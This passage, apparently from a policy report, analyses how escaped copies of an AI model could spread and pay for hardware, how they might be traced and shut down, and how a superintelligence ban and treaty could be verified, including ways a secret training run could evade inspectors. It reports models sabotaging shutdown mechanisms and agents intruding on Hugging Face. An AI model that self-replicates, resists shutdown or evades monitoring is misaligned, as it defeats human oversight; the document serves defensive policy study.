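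To spread, a copy must earn more than its rent. Suppose it earns $1,536 a day, twice its rent, and providers want a month's payment in advance. It saves $768 a day and can pay for a second copy after 30 days. If every new copy did equally well, one copy would become 4,096 in a year. Together they would occupy 65,536 processors and need to earn about $6.3 million a day. Long before then they would probably run short of customers or victims, and providers would notice thousands of similar new accounts.

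A copy on a hijacked machine has no rental costs, but a terabyte model would have to take over two large, expensive servers whose owner probably monitors their use. Small models can run on many more machines, and they are improving quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. If that still holds, scarce hardware limits the spread of a given level of ability for only about a year.

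### Containing copies and recalling them

Barnett and colleagues think that finding copies outside the developer's control could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". In their optimistic case, the copies have reached only a few data centres, which officials can locate and switch off. In their pessimistic case, many copies run on home computers or across a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and it is unclear whether anyone could shut them all down.

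For a model that needs sixteen data-centre processors, the optimistic case is more likely, at least in the first days. Few kinds of machine can run it, most of those machines belong to companies that keep records, and each copy needs either a steady income to pay for its hardware or a host that doesn't notice it. The pessimistic case fits small models much better, especially published ones that people run on purpose.

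Recalling the weights is much harder than stopping the copies that are running. A one-terabyte file fits on an ordinary disk, which costs little and uses no power while stored. Officials could switch off every running copy and still miss a stored one that someone starts a year later. A sensible aim would be to keep the number of running copies low enough that they do little harm, and to keep looking for new ones. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly separates incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". He argues that the impossible ones call for immediate investment in resilience, to limit what such an AI could attack.

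### Tracing copies and suspending their accounts

Investigators would probably start with the developer's network logs, which may show the internet address that received the weights. The provider behind that address could preserve the machine's contents as evidence and suspend the account. Payment records might then lead to other machines rented with the same account or card. Barnett and colleagues suggest that watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in a model's text, could also help identify what a copy has written. A watermark helps only if the developer built it in and the copy has not removed it.

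Suspending accounts one at a time could warn the remaining copies. In July OpenAI's agents shared information on a message board, and copies that did the same could move when one of them stopped posting. Investigators would do better to find as many copies as they can and have every provider suspend the accounts within the same few minutes, although waiting gives the copies longer to spread and do damage. Some honest customers would lose service by mistake, so providers would need a quick way to restore their accounts.

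Barnett and colleagues also propose making it harder for copies to earn money. Besides know-your-customer rules, they suggest that financial services and freelance work sites such as Upwork ask customers to prove they are human. They also suggest publicity campaigns urging people not to cooperate with rogue AI, since human helpers could open accounts, pass identity checks or plug in a machine for a copy.

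Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These should help it stop agents on its own systems before they escape, but would not stop a copy already running on someone else's server.

### What courts allowed against botnets

Courts have helped to disable harmful software on machines whose owners did not know it was there. In February 2010 a federal court in Virginia let Microsoft act against Waledac, a botnet that sent spam. The court ordered the company that runs the .com registry to disable 277 addresses that infected computers used to find their controllers. It did so without first hearing from the operators, whose names nobody knew. The order cut off most of the infected computers, but the software stayed on them, and a successor known as Waledac 2.0 appeared within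 a year.

In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut went further against the Coreflood malware, which had stolen banking passwords and infected more than two million computers. The government seized five control servers and 29 domain names. The court also let the government run a substitute server, which sent a stop command to infected American machines whenever they requested instructions. The government could not use this access to read the owners' files. Requests from American machines fell by about 90% within ten days. But the malware started again each time a computer restarted, so the server had to keep repeating the command. The FBI later removed the malware from some machines with their owners' written consent.

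These orders show that a judge can act quickly against software with no known operator, which would be useful against an escaped model. But both orders worked because the infected machines depended on a few control points. A copy of a model can act without outside instructions and keep running after it loses contact with other copies. Coreflood also had a built-in stop command, which a language model on a stranger's server would lack unless its developer had added one.

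A terabyte model is also easier to contain because fewer machines can run it than could run Coreflood, which worked on almost any Windows computer. A court order to a few dozen cloud companies could therefore cover many of the model's possible hosts, at least in countries whose courts cooperate. Perez proposes emergency authority to order such shutdowns at the infrastructure level. Officials would then not have to work out which existing law applies while copies spread.

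### Shutting down the internet and other last resorts

Vermeer examined three options that the United States might use, alone and at short notice, if copies of a rogue AI had spread worldwide and threatened human survival. The options were shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better wherever officials can identify the targets.

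An internet shutdown could go through any of three parts of the network.

| Target | What the government would have to control | Why the AI might keep communicating |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, which directs traffic between networks | Nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably outside the United States | It could send traffic through smaller or private networks |
| The domain name system, which turns names into numeric addresses | The 12 organisations that run the 13 root servers, nine of them based in the United States | It could use numeric addresses directly |
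| Exchange points and undersea cables | Hundreds of sites around the world | Private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain |

Vermeer considers the domain name system the most feasible target. Many networks keep local copies of its records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. The shutdown would harm people more than the AI, because domain names exist mainly for human convenience. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points and key groups of cables might disrupt most internet traffic, but more than 1,500 exchange points are active, and companies have built many private routes around them.

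Any of these shutdowns would damage banking, public safety, traffic control and power systems without deleting any copies. Officials would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise the search without the internet.

Nuclear explosions in space look even worse. A high-altitude blast produces an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics, but Vermeer estimates that each one creates a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. It would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the field tenfold, so the data centres that matter most might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

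The third option is to fight the AI with software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete its copies. The hunter/killer AI would have an advantage because a government could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. But to win, the hunter/killer AI might need so much independence that people would lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, although nobody has built them.

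His paper assumes an AI that has already spread around the world and can survive without human maintainers, so it supports a narrower conclusion than "escaped AI is unstoppable". Officials would not need these measures against a few dozen copies on rented processors.

### What governments have planned

China has gone furthest in its written plans. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The plan calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" of such emergencies, but listing AI does not by itself give officials a way to find a copy of a model.

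The United States has no comparable plan. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, points out that no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold, and that a duty to report incidents does not ensure a response. Lawmakers do recognise the risk. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice and a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal all mention loss of control.

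RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise, run four times, that tested how American officials might cope with a loss of control over AI. Participants played the president's senior security advisers and first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computers.

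Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. The responses they favoured against China, terrorists or a rogue AI were incompatible, so a wrong guess in the first week could have made the crisis worse. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that such a mistake is realistic, because OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. They also asked for secure communications, backup systems and faster analysis of unfamiliar AI models, which might require help from AI companies.

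RAND's four short exercises are better evidence of what officials would miss in a crisis than of how a crisis would end, because RAND chose how far the agents had spread. European governments have begun similar exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

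Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also planning for what would happen after a catastrophic attack, focusing mainly on educating members of Congress, according to the report that Ya Libnan reprinted. Many industry insiders told Axios in October that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

A government could prepare at little cost for the cases that are easier to contain. It could keep an emergency contact at every large cloud provider, draft court applications in advance, and agree with allies on how to pass on requests at night. It could also put harmless test programs on rented servers in several countries and measure how long investigators take to find and suspend them all. For the cases it cannot contain, Barnett and colleagues recommend circuit breakers that stop failures from spreading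 through stock markets, power grids and supply chains, and Perez wants essential services to have fallbacks that work without AI. A hospital or power company with such a fallback could disconnect an infected system before anyone had traced the copy running on it.

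## Halting development everywhere: the superintelligence ban bill and proposals for a treaty

Because a government may be unable to recall every copy of a dangerous model, it could try to stop anyone from training one. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do this in the United States, and researchers have drafted a treaty to do it worldwide. Both would stop developers whose models have shown no dangerous behavior, so they need a different justification from an order against a single model that has.

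### What the American bill would prohibit

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the superintelligence ban bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) lists it as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill has the same general aim.

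| Part of the American bill | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Permanently |
| Ban on "precursor characteristics" | AI that can help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify its own functions | Permanently |
| Pause on advanced AI | Systems trained with more than 10^25 operations | Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has written safety rules |
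| Charters and approvals | Companies that build advanced AI, and each advanced model before release | From the end of the pause |

Sanders and Casar narrowed their bill's definition of superintelligence during September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". That wording arguably covered chatbots already on sale, since they match most people at translation, programming and many exams. The later wording, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, requires a system to exceed people across most domains.

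The ban on precursors could still apply to existing models. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, it covers models that try to escape human oversight. In the shutdown experiments that Perez cites, some models sabotaged the mechanism for switching them off, which a strict official might consider an attempt to escape. The ban would clearly cover a model that copied itself to a rented server to avoid deletion, but it might not cover one that did so to finish a job faster, even though the copies would be just as hard to find.

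Casar also wants to ban "AI building AI", which Common Dreams describes as models building better versions of themselves without human input. A ban limited in this way would not cover developers' staff using AI to write code, as they do now, and a company could avoid it by keeping a person nominally in charge of an almost automatic process.

The pause would use the same threshold as the EU's presumption of systemic risk. An earlier Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), set its threshold ten times higher and let the Secretary propose a new definition by rule. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, the length of the pause would depend heavily on the executive. A president could end it early by approving weak rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty. An AI department could also take longer to set up than the Department of Homeland Security, which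 opened about two months after Congress created it in 2002. Homeland Security absorbed 22 existing agencies, whereas an AI department would have to recruit specialists whom companies pay far more.

Scripps News reports that after the pause, only companies with a federal charter could build advanced AI, and regulators could examine everything from their models to their offices and employees. These companies would submit plans before developing a model and obtain approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. This halt power is broader than the one either the AI Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act would create.

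A company that broke the law could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction. Destroying a model without a full hearing first would be hard to defend in court. Executives and others who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders and Casar also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Training a model to refuse to use these abilities would not be enough, because it would still have them.

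The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, despite support from some employees of leading AI companies. The Democrats' victory in November makes a hearing more likely but did not give them enough votes to override a veto. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and has called for a deal with China, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

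### Applying the definition to a model in training

Developers save versions of the weights during a training run, so an inspector could test one before the run ends. To apply the definition, the inspector would need a list of domains and a group of people to compare the model with, but the sponsors' summary provides neither.

Suppose the inspector tests a model in 20 domains, such as law, chemistry and sales. The model beats the average adult in 18, the average professional in 11 and the best specialists in three. Since "most" of 20 means at least 11, the model counts as superintelligent if compared with average adults or professionals, but is legal if compared with the best specialists. The result could also change if the inspector treated civil and criminal law as separate domains.

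The other half of the definition, the ability to disempower humanity, is even harder to apply. Nobody can safely test for that ability directly, so an inspector would have to measure skills such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning. The inspector would then have to judge whether those skills together were enough to disempower humanity, and two competent inspectors could easily disagree about that.

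A half-trained model may also look weaker than it is, because it often follows instructions badly until the developer fine-tunes it. The sponsors' first summary dealt with this by including systems that someone could "easily" modify to become superintelligent. Regulators could define "easily" as needing at most 1% of the computation already used. For a training run of 10^25 operations, that would be 10^23 operations, or about seven hours on 10,000 chips. The inspector would need access to those chips to do the extra training before testing the model.

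This vagueness is a serious fault in a law that can send people to prison, because a criminal law has to give fair notice of what it forbids. Landes notes that the definition would need to survive constitutional scrutiny. The recklessness requirement protects an executive who makes an honest mistake, but prosecutors would have to prove that the executive ignored a serious risk of crossing a threshold that experts cannot identify.

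Inspectors would rely mainly on the pause's compute threshold and on the plans filed before development. A plan could state how many chips the developer will use and for how long, when evaluators will test saved versions, and which scores will stop the run. An inspector could check the plan against the data centre's records. The ban on superintelligence would justify these limits, and the department would seldom have to prove that a particular model was superintelligent.

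### How countries would check one another

The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes such an agreement in much more detail. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing AI applications.

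A treaty to halt AI development would depend on verification, because its members would not trust one another's word. Some of the necessary mechanisms exist, but nobody has combined them into a system for checking compliance.

| Step | Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the chips | Factory, sales and customs records, with satellite images of data centres | Exists, though records are incomplete |
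| Confirm where a chip is | Timed replies to a trusted server | Prototype; Nvidia has built optional software |
| Gather the chips | Registered data centres with outside monitors | Proposed |
| Check workloads | Power and network measurements, and repeat calculations | Prototype |
| Limit what chips can do | Licences that expire unless a regulator renews them | Proposed, though some of the components exist |
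| Look for violations | Inspections at short notice | Exists for nuclear and chemical sites; proposed for AI |
| Respond to violations | Loss of chip supplies, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Exists in other fields; proposed for AI |

**Locating advanced chips** is easier than tracking software because few factories can make them. *Building the Pause Button*, a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI, suggests using this concentrated supply chain to control AI development. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most leading AI chips. Inspectors could get serial numbers from the factories and trace each chip to its owner. China makes AI chips without ASML's most advanced machines, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

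Records of chips already sold are less reliable, because smugglers and resellers have moved some of the chips. An error rate of 1% would leave 10,000 of every million chips unaccounted for.

A timed reply can narrow down a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Inspectors could use this method to detect that a chip had been moved to another continent, but not to identify which building in a city it was in or what it was computing.

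MIRI's draft would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a registered, monitored facility. An unregistered cluster would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove that it had trained a forbidden model.

Inside a registered centre, monitors would check that the chips were doing what their owner had declared. Training and inference tend to produce different patterns of power use and network traffic, so sensors could flag a suspicious group of machines. Inspectors could then ask for the recorded inputs and outputs of a few randomly chosen calculations, repeat them on a trusted machine, and compare the results. The owner would want that machine kept in a sealed room so that neither side could use it to steal secrets.

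The number of checks needed depends on the size of the secret run. If it used 10% of a centre's chips, 50 random checks would miss it only 0.5% of the time. If it used 1%, the same number of checks would miss it 61% of the time, and inspectors would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching it. These figures assume that the owner can neither predict which chips the inspectors will choose nor falsify the records.

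Reinforcement learning makes training harder to detect. The model spends much of its training time producing answers, which looks like ordinary inference, and updates its weights only afterwards. Monitors would have to find out whether anyone was using those answers to change a model.

**Licences built into chips** could limit a violation before diplomats had agreed on a response. A regulator would sign a digital licence for each chip, allowing it to run at full speed for a set period. When the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop, and the owner would have to pass an inspection to renew it. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, but no regulator has tested such a lock against a government trying to break it in its own laboratory. Most chips now in use would also need new software or replacement.

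*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett et al.) treats measures like these as a capacity that governments can build before deciding whether to use it. That is sensible, because a chip registry is useful for export controls even without a halt, and it would take too long to create during an emergency.

### How long a secret training run would take

An H100 chip running at about 40% of its theoretical maximum, a realistic rate for training, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ten thousand such chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they would need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to complete 10^25 operations. One thousand chips would need about 290 days.

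Better algorithms shorten these times. The MIRI draft estimates a threefold gain each year, and the table applies that estimate to a model as capable as one that needs 10^25 operations today.

| Number of chips | Today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 96 days | 32 days | 11 days |
| 100 | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 320 days | 107 days |

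A secret cluster of 1,000 chips is therefore a modest danger at first, because inspectors have most of a year to find it. After three years of progress at the same rate, the cluster could finish in 11 days. Regulators could lower the compute threshold each year, but they would then have to monitor many more universities and small companies.

The Closing Window, published in August 2026, argues that the ability to restrain AI is eroding, and the table shows one way that could happen. A halt might slow this erosion, since researchers test new algorithms by training models. MIRI's draft would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. That would keep the threshold effective for longer, but in the United States a ban on publishing such research would face much stronger free-speech objections than a limit on computing.

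Power use could expose a large secret cluster. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws roughly 14 megawatts, including servers and cooling, which is enough to show up in a utility's records and possibly in thermal satellite images. A cluster of 1,000 draws about 1.4 megawatts, which a factory could easily pass off as its own power use. A government that controls the utility could hide the larger cluster too, so inspectors would also need information from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

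A developer could also spread a training run over small clusters at many sites. A single cluster of 16 chips poses little threat because it would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. But 625 such clusters, with 10,000 chips in total, could reach the limit in under three days if they worked together without losing time.

Developers who split a training run across several sites to evade a ban would lose time exchanging updates. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 200 gigabytes of weights, which take about 27 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If each training step takes ten seconds, exchanging updates after every step would make the run impractically slow. Newer methods let each site work alone for about 500 steps, or 83 minutes, between exchanges. Communication would then take up about a quarter of the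 total time, which a developer determined to cheat might accept.

The start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model in 2024 on machines across three continents. The run is weak evidence that anybody could secretly train a frontier model across hundreds of scattered sites, because it used only about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of 10^25. It is much stronger evidence that a treaty cannot define a cluster by the building it occupies. MIRI's draft treaty therefore counts chips networked to work together as one cluster, wherever they are.

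### Responding to a violation in time

A treaty's members would probably first ask a country suspected of breaking it for an explanation and demand an inspection. If the country refused, they could cut off its supply of chips and impose sanctions. MIRI's draft would ultimately allow members to sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware. That threat might deter a small country, but an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat is much less credible against the two countries that matter most.

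Diplomacy could also be too slow. With 10,000 chips, a violator could pass 10^25 operations in 29 days. If intelligence agencies took two weeks to notice the cluster and diplomats spent two more arguing over access, the run would be nearly finished when inspectors arrived. Weekly licences would help, because if every chip's licence expired within seven days, the cluster could complete at most 2.4 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the 10^25.

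Countries may also hesitate to use the powers they have. Since 1997, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand an inspection of a suspicious site, but none is known to have done so. An AI treaty should therefore make surprise inspections routine, so that requesting one is not an accusation.

### Losing ground to China

President Trump objects to a pause on the grounds that the country that develops the most advanced AI will win. In September he told the United Nations General Assembly that "we're leading now over China by a lot," according to Roll Call. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

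The objection that a pause could end American developers' lead is a good one against the bill as its sponsors describe it, because the pause would start whether or not China accepted the same limits. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones, so a pause of a year or more could be long enough for them to catch up. The danger from superintelligence would remain, and Americans would have less influence over how others built it.

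The objection is much weaker against a verified treaty, which would stop both sides. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that companies' claims to be trapped in a race should not be accepted. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, according to Scripps News. He is right that governments could choose not to race, but each would want proof that the other had stopped. Congress could make the American pause conditional on equivalent Chinese limits and end it if China refused inspections. That would preserve the American lead, but it would also let Beijing decide whether and when the pause began.

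### Giving a few officials control of AI

A system able to stop dangerous training everywhere could also be used for other purposes. Whoever signs the chips' licences could favour some companies, slow a rival country's economy, or exempt their own government's military projects. The American bill creates a similar risk domestically, because the president would choose the head of a department that could withhold charters and destroy models. Trump has said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

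Supporters of a ban reply that a few people already have too much control. Casar objects to letting "a few billionaires" develop a technology they consider dangerous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council that AI companies in San Francisco cannot make the most important decisions alone. But giving those decisions to a few officials would still leave a small group in control.

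Better design could limit the abuse. A licence might need signatures from two of three independent bodies, so that no single government could cut off another's chips. Monitors could record how much computation customers use without reading their data. A ban on secret exemptions would be the hardest rule to enforce, because armed forces would be the least willing to admit inspectors.

### Benefits forgone

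ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, calls the proposed ban a "profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Missing out on these benefits would be a real loss, even though nobody could identify the patients whom an undeveloped drug might have saved.

Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI, and says he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Existing models and specialised systems below the threshold could still produce some of the benefits. The benefits lost would depend on how much progress needs larger general-purpose models and how long the limits last. Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence would be permanent unless Congress repealed it. MIRI's draft would last until development could proceed without the dangers it describes, so the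 limits could end if safety research succeeds, although nobody has agreed on a test for that.

In March, Sanders had proposed a broader restriction, a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until safety legislation passes (U.S. Congress, 2026). It would have delayed data centres for hospitals and banks as well as AI companies, while still allowing AI companies to train larger models in existing ones. Landes reports that about 33 of some 45 local measures to restrict data centres passed in November, but attributes the votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so they are poor evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence.

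### A surge when the pause ends

During a pause, researchers could keep improving algorithms and factories could keep making chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient and the number of chips doubled each year, a developer that restarted after two years could have 9 × 4 = 36 times as much effective computing power. A single jump might be more dangerous than the gradual progress it replaced, because evaluators would have had no intermediate models to test.

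Supporters could reduce the risk of a surge in development when the pause ends by controlling chip production and reopening in stages. Regulators might triple the threshold, wait six months while evaluators tested the resulting models, and decide whether to raise it again. At that pace, a 36-fold increase would take about two years. The companies and countries with the most unused chips would press for a faster schedule, so the treaty should fix the stages before the pause begins. The American bill has no such stages, though its requirement for approval before release would limit a surge somewhat.

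### What governments have agreed so far

Public campaigns have sought a treaty based on scientists' warnings. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Like the 2024 Beijing statement, it gave self-replication as one example of what to prohibit. A separate statement that October called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

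The companies have asked the UN for less than a halt. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council in September that countries should start with agreements everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with shared testing standards and incident reports. Altman also proposed common ways to measure AI's abilities and secure channels for warning other governments. None of this would stop a training run, but a later halt would be easier to check if countries measured computation and reported accidents in the same way.

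The United States and China have agreed on much less than a halt. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

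The incident channel could be useful immediately if AI agents from one country broke into computers in the other, because officials could use it to say that the attack was an accident and ask for help stopping it. It does not limit training or give either side a right to inspect. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called during the summit week for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". A trial at one data centre in each country would be a practical first step towards inspections. Each side could declare a harmless training run and let the other's inspectors try to confirm its size, while engineers tried to hide a second run from them.
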